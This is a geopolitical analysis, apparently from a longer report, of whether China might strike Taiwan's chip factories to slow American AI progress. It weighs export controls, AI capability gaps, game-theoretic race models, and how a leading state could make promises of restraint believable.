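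China would also have to overtake the stock of chips that American companies already own. Epoch AI's import figures imply that 72% of the world's AI computing power has ended up in the United States since 2022 and about 10% in China. If those shares held in January 2026, the United States had about 11 million H100 equivalents and China about 1.5 million. Adding a million a year, China would need about nine years to catch up, even if the United States never received another chip. In Epoch's optimistic case for Chinese memory production, Huawei could make 12 to 18 million H100 equivalents in 2030 alone. China could conceivably overtake the United States around then, but only if its expansion went very well and the United States had rebuilt almost nothing.

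The total number of chips in each country might not decide the race, however. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* counts 14.3 million American AI chips and 4.6 million Chinese ones at the end of 2025, but it focuses on whether China can concentrate enough chips. If the Chinese government gave one developer most of the country's chips, that developer could compete with an American company that had a small share of the much larger American total.

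Hendrycks and colleagues may also underestimate how much a war would hurt China's own fabs. SMIC's 7-nanometre process depends almost completely on Western equipment, as Thompson pointed out in Stratechery. If the equipment manufacturers stopped supplying parts and repairs, Chinese output could decline even if the fabs weren't bombed. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* agrees with Hendrycks and colleagues, however, arguing that it would be hard to cut off Chinese chip production without bombing the fabs.

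In October 2026 Epoch AI estimated that China is 2.7 times as exposed to semiconductor supply shocks as the United States. This seems to contradict Hendrycks and colleagues, but both can be right, because the estimate covers the whole economy and Hendrycks and colleagues are concerned with AI. An attack is more attractive to China the more it would slow American AI, which increases p₀ − p₁. But it is less attractive the more it would hurt the Chinese economy, which increases L, the value of the Taiwanese chips that China would lose.

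### How export controls lower China's own loss

China can't lose chips it was never going to get, so every restriction on selling it finished AI chips, or on making them for it in Taiwan, reduces L. A lower L also reduces K, the expected net cost of attacking.

The AI part of L has shrunk quickly. Tom's Hardware reported in May 2026 that Nvidia had supplied the vast majority of Chinese cloud companies' AI chips eighteen months earlier, and that Jensen Huang now put its share of the Chinese market at zero. Beijing's pressure on buyers contributed to that fall, so Washington could not reverse it by lifting controls alone.

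L also includes ordinary chips for phones, cars and machinery. Mainland customers still provided 7% of TSMC's revenue in early 2026, according to *Taiwan region reportedly mulls new chip sales ban on Chinese mainland* in the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper. In the basic model, lowering L from 8 to 2 was enough to switch the best choice from waiting to attacking. If AI chips made up 6 of those 8 units, cutting them off completely would be enough to cause that switch.

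Controls on chipmaking tools can have the opposite effect. As long as SMIC lacks the best machines, it cannot replace what TSMC makes, so access to TSMC is worth more to China. But this raises L only if China has that access. Current policy blocks both the tools and the chips, which keeps Chinese AI weak but leaves China with less to lose in Taiwan.

Congress may tighten the tool controls further. In April 2026 a House committee advanced the Match Act, a bill to close gaps in the controls on sales to China from the United States, Japan and the Netherlands. Chinese officials prepared countermeasures and reportedly summoned American diplomats to complain, according to TimesLIVE's *China criticises US chip equipment bill in run-up to Beijing talks* (2026). Their reaction suggests that they do not expect to replace foreign tools soon.

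### Thompson's remedy and Amodei's objection

In the Stratechery essay of February 2025, Thompson proposed dropping the controls on chips but tightening those on tools. Chinese companies could then buy Nvidia's best processors and Huawei could manufacture at TSMC, but SMIC would lose the loopholes through which it gets Western equipment. The aim was to make China depend on Taiwan again and give the United States time to build its own fabs. Thompson conceded that parts of the plan were distasteful and even dangerous.

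In the model, the remedy discourages an attack in two ways. It raises L, which in turn raises K. It also helps China catch up sooner, which leaves the leader less time to get a decisive capability first. Suppose the remedy cuts the time China expects to need from three years to two. After two years, the leader would have 400 units without an attack and 130 with one. The attack would change the outcome only if the requirement lay between 130 and 400, a narrower range than 170 to 800, so p₀ − p₁ would probably be smaller.

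Dario Amodei's objection is that the chips would strengthen Chinese AI, with what Amodei called "incredible national security implications". The attack inequality has no term for this, because it describes what the rival stands to lose, and Amodei is worried about what the leader stands to lose. Let *q* be the chance that the *rival* gets a decisive capability first. Thompson's remedy makes an attack less likely but raises *q*. It is good for the leader if

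(fall in the chance of attack) × (loss from an attack) > (rise in *q*) × (loss from the rival's lead).

Suppose the leader would lose 60 from an attack and 100 from a decisive Chinese lead. If the remedy raised *q* by 7 percentage points, it would add an expected loss of 7, so it would have to lower the chance of an attack by almost 12 points to be worthwhile. The more likely someone thinks war is, the more they will favor Thompson's position over Amodei's.

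The rise in *q* could be large. A report summarized by TrendForce, a market research firm, considers what would happen if Nvidia sold China three million H200 chips in 2026. The H200 has about the same processing power as an H100, so the sale would give China more than three times the computing power of Huawei's entire output for the year.

Those chips would also keep running after an attack on Taiwan, which is a serious weakness in Thompson's plan. China could buy chips for several years and then attack, losing only future deliveries. The plan would deter China only as long as it needed more chips, but China would keep the strength it had gained from those it had already bought. Renting China computing power in data centres outside its territory would suit Thompson's purpose better, because the owners could cut off their Chinese customers on the day of an attack. The American rules of November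 2026 restrict such rentals too.

Thompson also assumed that Chinese companies would take the offer, and they probably would. Epoch AI recounts that when DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's chips, it couldn't complete a run even with Huawei's engineers on site, and it went back to Nvidia. Beijing would also have little reason to consider banning the use of foreign foundries if Chinese companies didn't want to use them.

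The Chinese government is less willing to accept American chips. Ding Xuexiang, a vice-premier, reportedly warned large AI users that anyone who refused domestic chips was a traitor. According to 聯合新聞網, senior officials had taken offence when the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said that selling China Nvidia's "fourth best" product would keep it dependent on American technology. Chinese leaders know that the offer is meant to keep China dependent, and a government seriously considering an attack would have the most reason to turn it down.

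## How much the capability gap matters to the rival

Starting a war to slow the leader down is worthwhile only if the rival expects to lose a great deal, V, by coming second. In the basic model, an attack lowers the leader's chance of success by 25 percentage points, so V has to exceed 80 when K is 20, or 120 when K is 30.

V depends mainly on whether the capability would really let the United States dominate China. Suppose, for illustration, that domination would cost China 200, while merely coming second in an important technology would cost it 20. If Chinese leaders put the chance of domination at *d*, then

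V = 200*d* + 20(1 − *d*) = 20 + 180*d*.

V passes 80 when *d* is above one third, and 120 when *d* is above 56%. (The basic model handled the same doubt by lowering p₀ and p₁. Either method works, but using both would count the doubt twice.)

| Illustrative belief about the capability | *d* | V | Best response at K = 20 | Best response at K = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almost certainly not decisive | 5% | 29 | Wait | Wait |
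| Perhaps decisive | 40% | 92 | Attack | Wait |
| Probably decisive | 80% | 164 | Attack | Attack |

A war over Taiwan could bring down the Chinese government or turn nuclear, which could be as disastrous for China as losing its independence. In the middle row, an attack lowers the chance of domination by 0.25 × 40%, or 10 percentage points. If it raised the chance of an equally disastrous war by much more than that, China would do better to wait, even if no number is large enough to express how bad either outcome would be.

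### How a lead could become decisive

American and Chinese AI models are less than a year apart. The usual argument that such a small gap could be decisive for a great power is that AI could speed up its own development. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes how AI systems could help design better AI systems and chips, which would help design still better ones. It cites a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI experts, more than half of whom gave at least even odds that technological progress would become over ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks. If progress were ten times faster, a seven-month lead would be worth almost six years of progress at today's pace.

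In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Karl Mueller of RAND lists four advantages that believers in AGI expect it to give a state: military and cyber weapons that nobody can resist, defences against a large nuclear strike, explosive economic growth, and tools for manipulating other countries' politics.

The most alarming possibility for China is probably losing its nuclear deterrent. Rendall and colleagues discuss fears that AI could find and destroy an opponent's submarines and mobile missile launchers, or run a missile defence that nothing could get through. The United States could then threaten China without fearing retaliation, and V would be close to 200.

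### Why it might not be decisive

The political scientist James Fearon thinks this fear is mistaken. In his chapter of the same collection, he argues that a country that can destroy some of an attacker's cities is too dangerous to invade, whatever AI the attacker has. A disarming first strike would require thousands of uncertain steps to go right at once, and nobody could test it beforehand. The threatened country could also respond with decoys, better-hidden weapons and new ways to deliver them. Missile defence has similar problems.

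Fearon's example is North Korea, whose economy is tiny compared with America's. The United States has thousands more nuclear warheads, but they have not noticeably helped it make North Korea stop developing its own. Fearon compares war before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the stronger side wins. He compares a crisis between nuclear powers to an auction in which each side bids by accepting more risk of nuclear war, so the side that cares more can win even if it is weaker. On this view, China could resist American demands on anything it considered vital, and *d* would be low.

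But V might still be substantial. Fearon accepts that better AI could help a country take or defend territory in a conventional war. If American AI made Taiwan much easier to defend, China could lose its chance of taking the island without facing domination. Suppose this raised China's loss from coming second from 20 to 60. Then, even with *d* at 5%, V would rise from 29 to 67, not far below the threshold of 80.

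A lead also takes time to use. Fearon points out that even a brilliant design for a drone swarm needs factories, trained units and thousands of small decisions that people with conflicting interests have to agree on. In 2025, Mueller expected AGI no earlier than the 2030s and thought economies and armed forces would need more than a few years after that to adopt it widely. His date now looks late, but his point about adoption is still good, at least for anything that has to be built. It is weaker for cyberattacks, which need no factories. Fearon himself says an AI that could disable an enemy's military networks while protecting its own side's could greatly strengthen conventional forces, at least in the short run.

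Mueller adds that China may not mind coming second. It could let the Americans make the breakthrough, copy it through espionage, and then try to put it to better use. Destroying TSMC would undermine this strategy, because it would slow the work China planned to copy. Chinese leaders might also doubt that Washington could control an AGI that belonged to a private company. Rendall and colleagues judge that China does not yet seem determined to race to superintelligence.

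As in the basic model, China's decision depends on the V its leaders believe in, even if Fearon is right that this V is far too high. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports that in a series of RAND exercises, participants who thought AGI would give its first owner an advantage recommended a more aggressive response than the others did. But the participants were advising the American government, and there seems to be no comparable evidence about Chinese officials.

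### The gap in late 2026

At the end of November 2026, the best public Chinese models were roughly six to nine months behind the best American ones. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* cites an Epoch AI estimate of six to seven months between GLM 5.3, from the Chinese company Zhipu, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. The article suggests that the gap could grow to nine months as Chinese developers lose access to rented chips and find American models harder to copy. A nine-month gap would not be unusual, since Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14.

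Evaluators disagreed about whether China was catching up with the US. In May, according to The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race*, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation put DeepSeek V4 Pro eight months behind and found that the gap was widening, while an index from the independent testing company Artificial Analysis showed it holding steady. By July, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*, the UK's AI Security Institute estimated that leading Chinese models were four to seven months behind, down from six to ten for most of 2025. Its estimate covered only open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

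Test scores are even harder to interpret. In October a DeepSeek model scored 81.1 on the LiveBench benchmark and Anthropic's scored 83.4, a difference of 3%, according to Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%*. In November the best Chinese model scored 47 on the Artificial Analysis index, 28% below Claude Fable 5.2's 65. The 3% figure is probably less informative, because a test on which both models do well can hide a large difference on harder problems.

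The gap in cyber capability, which might matter soonest in a conflict, is also disputed. Tom's Hardware considers cybersecurity one of the areas where Chinese models are weakest. But in August, Zhipu said that GLM 5.3 had beaten Anthropic's Mythos 5 on an important cybersecurity benchmark, according to Semafor's *New Chinese model adds to AI competition* (2026).

### Is the lead growing?

The best evidence that AI is speeding up its own development comes from an 11-week study of Anthropic by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR studied the company's internal data and interviewed its staff. In November 2026 it estimated that Anthropic's models were improving 1.9 times as fast on the company's own capability index as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 (*How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, The Indian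 Express). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, though it considered this number very uncertain (*Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA*, "Anthropic Has Not Put the Brakes on AI", Infobae, 2026).

The index may exaggerate the real improvement because it measures tasks that are easy to check, and progress in the earlier period may have been unusually slow. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR found most useful. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said publishing it could give other developers a roadmap for going faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He added that, by METR's account, AI could not yet make the most important contributions to training new models on its own.

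METR did not study Chinese companies, so its finding does not show that the American lead is growing. Epoch AI finds that the best score on its index of AI capabilities has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. At that pace, a seven-month lead is about 8 points. If American progress doubled to 28 points a year while Chinese progress stayed at 14, the lead after a year would be 22 points, which China would need 19 months to gain. If China also sped up to 28 points a year, the lead would stay at 8 points, which China could gain in less than four months. The Decoder notes that Chinese developers say their models are speeding up their research too. But AI needs chips to do research, and China has far fewer of them.

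The capability gap can also grow while the gap in months stays the same. If both countries doubled their pace and China still trailed by seven months, the American lead would grow from 8 points to 16. These comparisons also use public models, although companies have stronger unreleased ones. Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic's acceleration becomes clear only when its unreleased models are included. The real American lead may therefore be larger than the lead in public models, though Chinese companies could have unreleased models too.

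Copying works in the other direction. The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026) reports that in September 2026 three US security agencies accused Chinese developers of extracting capabilities from American models through distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. Several Chinese companies deny that distillation explains their progress. In October, Anthropic described stronger defences against it. If these defences work, the American lead will last longer, but China will also have more to fear from that lead. This raises V and, as with export controls, can make an attack on TSMC more attractive.

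### Two models of what it means to lose

Two published models of the AI race make nearly opposite assumptions about the country that comes second. Neither includes an attack on the leader's chip supply.

David Tan's *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* assumes that the winner takes almost everything. Let Z be the value of AGI, π the chance that it is safe, D the damage if it isn't, I the cost of deploying it and *f* the follower's share of the benefits. (Tan uses other letters for some of these.) The payoffs are

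leader: (1 − *f*)πZ − (1 − π)D − I

follower: *f*πZ − (1 − π)D.

Tan sets *f* close to zero. If Z = 100, π = 0.6, D = 200 and I = 10, deploying first is worth 60 − 80 − 10 = −30, and letting the other country deploy is worth −80. Each country would rather deploy first, even though it expects to lose. Tan calls this the "suicide region". Raising D to 1,000 changes the payoffs to −350 and −400, but the difference is still 50, so fear of a worse disaster does not slow the race.

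An attack on TSMC would change this result because it might stop the leader from deploying AGI at all. The damage D then matters a great deal. Tan describes the follower as losing its sovereignty, but the payoffs don't subtract anything for this, so suppose that it is a loss of 100. The rival's loss when the leader deploys is then

V = 100π + (1 − π)D.

If D is 20, V is 68 and the rival waits. If D is 200, V is 140 and the rival attacks even when K is 30. A greater danger from AI therefore makes an attack more attractive, although it does not affect the decision to race. This holds only if the attack makes a disaster less likely overall. If China then built an equally dangerous system itself, the attack would only have postponed the disaster. Chinese leaders might believe that their own developers would be more careful. Tan shows that a similar belief gives each country an extra reason to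 deploy first.

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) assumes that coming second is still worth something, because a country can adopt AGI that another has developed. The first country gets A and the second gets B, which is smaller but positive. Each country chooses between a normal pace and a faster, riskier one. If both choose the same pace, each has a 50% chance of being first. If only one speeds up, the slower country's chance falls to *x*. Speeding up alone therefore gains a country (0.5 − *x*)(A − B), but it also imposes a cost *c* on both countries. This cost covers misuse of AI, conflict between great powers and AI that escapes human control.

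Suppose that A = 100, B = 20 and *x* = 0.2. Speeding up then gains a country 0.3 × 80 = 24. If *c* is 10, the race is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country speeds up whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither did. If *c* is 40, each prefers the normal pace as long as the other keeps to it, which makes the race a coordination game. They could still both speed up, because a country that expects the other to do so gains nothing by holding back.

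In this model one of the two countries is certain to develop AGI, so an attack on TSMC could change only which one. If an attack raised China's chance of being first by 25 percentage points, it would be worth 0.25 × (100 − 20) = 20, just enough to justify a K of 20. A 25-point gain is a generous assumption, because China would find it much harder to overtake the United States than to delay it. If B were 50 instead of 20, the same gain would be worth only 12.5 and China would wait. B could therefore determine whether China attacks, and the United States can raise it by sharing the benefits of AI, if China believes that the sharing will last.

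The possibility of an attack could also restrain the leader. If speeding up brought a 50% chance of an attack in which the United States would lose 60, the country's expected loss from speeding up would rise from 10 to 40, more than the 24 it stood to gain. The United States would then prefer to keep the normal pace if it expected China to do the same. But the threat would not restrain China, and it might not make the race safer. Root, whose games do include pre-emptive strikes, finds that they add to instability.

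### When the incentive to attack is strongest

Abraham and colleagues also show that the temptation to race grows as AGI gets closer. In a many-round version of their game, restraint lasts only if its benefits in each round outweigh the temptation to speed up. With *c* at 10, the benefit of restraint must be at least 14 per round if AGI has a 50% chance of arriving in each round, but only about 1.6 if the chance is 10%.

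The incentive to attack TSMC is different because an attack can come too late. In the example of installed and new chips, where China needed three years to catch up, an attack changed the outcome only if the capability required between 170 and 800 units of computing power. Without an attack, the leader would reach 170 units in about nine months and 800 in three years, so the capability has to be between nine months and three years away. If it is further off, China catches up in time without attacking.

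A seven-month gap is consistent with needing three years to catch up. The gap is the time China takes to reach a level that American companies have already reached, often with the help of those companies' published work and their models' outputs. Catching up with the companies themselves takes longer because they keep improving. If China needed five years instead, an attack would make a difference only if the capability were between about two and five years away.

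Nobody knows how far away the capability is, so the benefit of attacking depends on how likely Chinese leaders think it is to arrive within that period. In the three-year example, that probability is p₀ − p₁.

| Illustrative belief | Under 9 months away | 9 months to 3 years | Over 3 years | V* at K = 20 | V* at K = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imminent | 80% | 15% | 5% | 133 | 200 |
| In between | 20% | 60% | 20% | 33 | 50 |
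| Basic model | 15% | 25% | 60% | 80 | 120 |
| Distant | 5% | 10% | 85% | 200 | 300 |

The thresholds are lowest in the second row, where a fairly modest V would be enough to lead to an attack. In the earlier example, Chinese leaders who agreed with Fearon about nuclear deterrence but expected to lose their chance of taking Taiwan had a V of 67. They would attack in this row and wait in all the others.

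Faster progress moves the capability through this period sooner. If it was three years away at the old pace, doubling the pace would put it 18 months away, when an attack could still stop it. Mowshowitz writes that a naive extrapolation from METR's report puts AI that can fully take over its own improvement less than a year away. A decisive military capability would presumably take longer, but on such a forecast the time in which an attack could help China may already be running out. If most of the acceleration comes from better research rather than more chips, cutting off the chips may achieve less than this example suggests.

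China would also have to know roughly how far the United States had progressed. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay on threats to attack AI projects, argues that intelligence about a rival's progress would rarely be reliable enough to justify a war, and that there is no obvious point to strike. This uncertainty should lead Chinese leaders to assign some probability to each of the three periods, which weakens the case for attacking at any particular time.

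In the Kreps and colleagues collection, Sarah Kreps sees uncertainty as the main danger because governments may misjudge how far ahead a rival is. She suggests that a faster, more open race could be more stable. The example partly supports this, since doubling the pace of progress would halve the time during which an attack looked useful. But Miles Brundage argues in the same collection that speed makes developers careless and increases the risk of conflict. A government that thought it had only months to act would also have less time to discover that it was wrong.

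## Shifting power and promises that cannot be trusted

A war over Taiwan would destroy factories, trade and lives that both countries want to preserve. If China feared American AI enough to fight, the United States could offer a deal that both would prefer to war, such as slower development or a share of the technology. The basic model leaves out such deals because the rival can only attack or wait.

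### Why a deal should exist

Fearon (1995) showed in *Rationalist explanations for war* that, under very broad conditions, rational states have some settlement that both prefer to a costly fight. Suppose, for illustration, that everything China and the United States dispute is worth 1, that each has an even chance of winning a war, and that the war would destroy a fifth of the value. Fighting is then worth 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 to each. Any division that gives each side at least 0.4 is at least as good as war for both, and they can split the remaining 0.2 between them.

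Yet states do fight, and Fearon found essentially two rational explanations. One is that governments have private information about their strength and resolve, and reasons to misrepresent it. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI could make this worse, because nobody can count AI the way they count missiles and because one country may have secretly broken into the other's networks before a crisis. Both countries could then go to war expecting to win.

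The other explanation is a commitment problem, in which a bargain fails because one side will later have the power and the motive to break it. The problem would remain even if each country knew everything about the other's AI. The United States could promise today never to threaten the Chinese government's survival, but nobody could hold it to that promise if it later gained a decisive advantage.

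Powell (2006) argues that disputes over something that can't be divided are also commitment problems. Taiwan is one such case, since Beijing and Taipei cannot each govern the whole island. If a war would give China the island with a probability of 50%, both sides would do better to toss a coin for it, because the odds would be the same and nothing would be destroyed. No government would agree to this, mainly because the loser would refuse to hand Taiwan over. Powell compares this to a contract dispute, where arbitration saves both companies the cost of a trial only if the loser can't go to court anyway.

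### How fast power can shift before bargaining fails

Powell's model shows when a commitment problem leads to war. Two states divide a "pie" of size 1 every year. One of them is declining. If it fights now, it wins with probability *p* and keeps the whole pie for good, but the war destroys a share *d* of every year's pie. (In this model *d* has nothing to do with the chance of domination.) A benefit next year is worth only δ times as much as the same benefit this year, so a yearly benefit of 1 that lasts forever is worth 1/(1 − δ). Fighting now is therefore worth

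*p*(1 − *d*)/(1 − δ).

If the declining state waits, it can get at most the whole pie this year. From next year its chance of winning a war is only *p*′. In the simplest version, the rising state then offers it no more than fighting would bring, which is *p*′(1 − *d*) a year. Waiting is worth at most

1 + δ*p*′(1 − *d*)/(1 − δ).

The declining state fights if the first amount is larger. Multiplying both by 1 − δ and rearranging gives

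(*p* − δ*p*′)(1 − *d*) > 1 − δ.

Suppose δ = 0.9, *d* = 0.2 and *p* = 0.5. If *p*′ is 0.3, the left side is 0.184 and the right side is 0.1, so the result is war. If *p*′ is 0.45, the left side is 0.076, so the result is peace.

Dividing the left side by 1 − δ gives the concession that would keep the peace this year. For a fall to 0.45, the concession is 0.76 of the pie. For a fall to 0.3, it is 1.84 pies, but the rising state has only one to give. It would promise to give the rest in later years, but by then it would be strong enough to break the promise.

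Whether a shift in power leads to war depends on its speed as well as its size. If the declining state's chance of winning fell from 0.5 to 0.3 in four yearly steps of 0.05, the rising state would have to concede 0.76, 0.72, 0.68 and 0.64 of the pie in successive years. It could make all of these concessions, so the same total decline would not have to end in war.

Powell's own test predicts certain war in fewer cases than this simple version. It assumes the rising state offers the most it can credibly promise, which is everything beyond what it could secure by fighting. The declining state would then receive all the value that peace saves in later years, and war would be certain only if the declining state's chance of winning fell below about 17%.

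| Illustrative fall in the chance of winning | Concession needed if the rising state later keeps all the savings from peace | Concession needed if it later gives them all away |
|---|---|---|
| From 50% to 45% | 0.76 (peace) | None (peace) |
| From 50% to 30% | 1.84 (war) | 0.04 (peace) |
| From 50% to 10% | 3.28 (war) | 1.48 (war) |

A decisive advantage would make the optimistic column hard to believe. If the leader could defeat the rival with almost no losses, it would gain little from peace and so have little reason to offer concessions.

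### What this means for AI and TSMC

In the AI race, China is the declining state. The pie is whatever the two countries dispute, including Taiwan's status, influence in Asia and freedom from American coercion. *p* is China's chance of winning a war now, and *p*′ is its chance once the United States has much better AI.

δ measures how much Chinese leaders care about the future. A patient government is *more* likely to fight, because the loss of power would last. If δ were 0.95, even the fall to 45% would lead to war in the simple version (0.058 against 0.05).

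*d* is the share of the pie that war would destroy, so it plays part of the role of K in the basic model. With a fall to 30%, China would fight only if *d* were below about 57%, and a nuclear war would destroy far more than that.

The main difference from Powell's model is that a war there settles the dispute for good, while a strike on TSMC might only delay the shift in power. Suppose that after a strike China gets 0.4 of the pie each year until the shift arrives, and 0.24 each year from then on. A strike that delays the shift by three years is worth 2.83 in total to China, while waiting is worth up to 3.16 if the United States gives up the whole pie this year. Conceding about two thirds of the pie would be enough to make waiting as good as striking, so a deal is possible. If the United States conceded the whole pie, a strike would have to delay the shift by at least seven years to be better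 than waiting, more than twice the longest delay in the example of installed and new chips. But if China could use three years to catch up, the shift might never come, and a strike would be more like Powell's war.

The two countries could also bargain over how fast power shifts. In the simple version with *p* = 0.5, peace is possible if the American lead grows slowly enough that China's chance of winning is still above about 42% next year. That makes an agreement on the pace of AI more promising than a pledge about how the United States will behave once it is dominant. But China would have to verify the pace, which would be hard because the best American models are often unreleased.

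Chips are an awkward concession because they are themselves a source of power. Powell discusses similar cases, such as Czechoslovakia in the Munich crisis, where giving way once weakens a state's position in the next round of bargaining. Fearon had found that this need not cause war if each concession changes the balance of power only slightly. In Powell's version, war requires a sudden jump in that balance of at least *d*/(1 − *d*), which is 25 percentage points when *d* is 0.2. Selling China chips in small batches probably wouldn't cause such a jump, unless one batch took China across the threshold to a decisive capability.

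In *An Economic Theory of War*, Monteiro and Debs (2018) call large and rapid economic shifts "exceedingly rare". People who expect AI to speed up its own development think AI will be an exception, and they may be right, but ordinary economic growth gives Chinese leaders little reason to plan for such a shift.

Powell also describes two ways war can start without a foreign country suddenly growing stronger. A ruling faction may fight if victory would help it stay in power, even when the country as a whole would do better to settle. This could matter in China, where Xi has tied his legacy to unification. A state may also fight because deterring a rival forever is too expensive. In 1953 President Eisenhower worried that the cost of staying ahead of the Soviet Union "would either drive us to war" or into some form of dictatorship. Either country could have a similar worry about an AI race with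 no end in sight.

### How likely is a preventive attack?

In *Import AI 430*, Clark (2025) quotes the four variables that Burdette and Demelash of RAND use to assess the risk of preventive war over AGI. They are the expected shift in the balance of power, how well preventive strategies would work, what a state would lose by using them, and whether leaders think conflict is inevitable.

The first three have close counterparts in the basic model. The expected shift affects V, the effectiveness of an attack is p₀ − p₁, and the loss from attacking is K. The fourth also affects V, since an American lead is more frightening to a government that expects the United States to use it. Inevitability may also reduce K, because a war that would happen anyway is not an extra loss.

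Burdette and Demelash used three scenarios to conclude that such a war is unlikely, and that it is more likely to be fought to preserve a monopoly than to prevent one. The final version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, keeps both conclusions but compares "preventive attacks" rather than wars, a term that better fits a limited strike on TSMC.

Both conclusions weaken the case for expecting such a strike. China would be trying to prevent an American monopoly, which is the less likely kind of attack. But Taiwan differs from the general case in ways that make an attack easier. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* argues that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons, whereas an attack on TSMC would be concentrated on one island and need not touch American soil. China and the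 United States also already see Taiwan as a possible cause of war, which makes conflict seem harder to avoid. A low estimate of the chance of preventive attacks over AGI in general may therefore be somewhat too low for TSMC.

Rendall and colleagues are also doubtful about preventive war. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and it is hard to imagine one nuclear power attacking another over apparently harmless research. They think this could change if the other side's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself, and that a race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to become a war. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's theory to the same race and is more pessimistic. It argues that there is a significant risk of war before one state develops superintelligence, mostly because of commitment problems.

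Much of this disagreement is about what leaders will believe. According to the RAND report, an attack is most likely if they expect explosive growth, decisive military advantages, rapid change and a lasting benefit from being first. Clark points out that teaching governments how powerful AI may become could therefore make war more likely. He doesn't recommend keeping them ignorant. Keeping them ignorant would hardly work with China anyway, since its leaders can read what American AI companies publish.

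The report also says that leaders might gamble on war, but only if they believed that AGI would shift power permanently, that this would leave them at the mercy of enemies set on destroying them, and that force could prevent it without causing a general war. The United States might be able to change the second belief by showing that it would not use its lead to destroy anyone.

### How a leader could make its promise believable

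Patell and Guest call this strategy restraint. The United States would still develop powerful AI but commit not to use it to threaten other countries' survival. They argue that the United States would benefit from this too, because it would avoid a war. During the Cold War, the United States sometimes designed its nuclear forces for stability rather than for the best chance of winning.

In this game, only State A knows whether it is restrained or aggressive, and it can send a costly signal before State B decides whether to fight. But an aggressive A also wants to look restrained until it is strong enough to attack.

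Suppose an aggressive leader would gain 100 by breaking its promise and dominating the rival. Whether a signal works depends on when the leader bears the loss attached to it, and whether the leader can avoid that loss by keeping its promise.

| Kind of signal | When the leader pays | Gain from breaking the promise if the signal costs 60 | Gain if it costs 120 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later, only if it breaks the promise | 40 | −20 |
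| Sunk costs | Now, whatever it does later | 100 | 100 |
| Installment costs | Later, whatever it does | 100 | 100 |
| Reducible costs | Now, with a refund if it keeps the promise | 40 | −20 |

The leader can **tie its hands** by making a public promise that would damage its reputation if broken. In the game, this works if the damage is at least as large as the gain from domination. Both kinds of leader would then make the promise and keep it, so B could safely wait without knowing which kind it faced. But American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to China, especially if the United States benefited. Other countries normally punish broken promises in later dealings, though a state that dominated the world might not need their goodwill.

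**Sunk costs** are expenses the leader takes on now to show that it is serious, as a state does when it mobilizes troops to show that it will fight. They cannot show that the leader will be restrained, because money already spent does not make domination less attractive. An aggressive leader would spend the money just as willingly as a restrained one. It has more to gain from avoiding a preventive war, because it plans to use the advantage that peace would give it.

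**Installment costs** continue into the future, like the cost of maintaining a nuclear base in an allied country. They have the same weakness as sunk costs, because the leader pays them whether or not it keeps its promise.

Patell and Guest find reducible costs more promising. A government that builds bomb shelters spends money now but recovers some of it if war comes, because the shelters reduce its losses. To support a promise of restraint, the government would instead have to recover the cost if peace holds. For example, the United States could put valuable assets in escrow with a third party, which would return them only if the United States kept its promise.

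If the third party returned the assets on a fixed date, an aggressive leader could wait for that date. Patell and Guest therefore suggest using AI chips. The United States could keep many of its chips in a country it did not control and use them remotely as long as it kept its promise. If it broke the promise, the host could seize or destroy the chips. The United States might try to take them back by force, but it would have to do that while also attacking the rival.

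TSMC already works a little like such an escrow. As long as American AI depends on factories within China's reach, the United States has something to lose if China comes to fear for its survival. But it is a poor escrow, because the factories belong to a Taiwanese company, China could destroy them even if the United States kept its promise, and the United States might already have enough chips installed by the time it broke its promise.

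The leader could instead offer a **foreclosure guarantee**, which would make domination impossible rather than costly. It could build AI that lacked the most threatening capabilities, or AI that refused to help destroy another state even when its operators ordered it to. Such a guarantee would reassure China completely if China could be sure of it.

Developers cannot yet make AI reliably refuse to design weapons. China would have to check every powerful system it knew about and be sure there were no secret ones. Even a system that refused to design weapons could make scientific discoveries that led to them, or help build a successor without the same limits. Patell and Guest consider weapons that could fire only after an enemy attack, but either side might deceive the sensors. A weapon that shut down outside a permitted area would be easier to trust, because it would only need to detect its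 own location.

### Why large shifts and new governments weaken promises

Patell and Guest identify two problems that affect nearly all these measures. The first, the power shift problem, is that AI may change how much a penalty matters. Suppose the United States put assets worth 120 in escrow to back a promise not to dominate, when domination was worth 100. If AI then made domination worth 1,000, the United States would gain 880 by breaking its promise. A penalty large enough to prevent that might be impossible for an American government to accept today.

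The type shift problem is that a government's intentions can change. China might trust the current president and still doubt the next one, or doubt that anyone would stay restrained after gaining so much power. If each new president had an 80% chance of keeping the promise, there would be only a 51% chance that three in a row would keep it. Washington loosened its policy on AI chips and then tightened it again within 2026, which shows how quickly such decisions can change.

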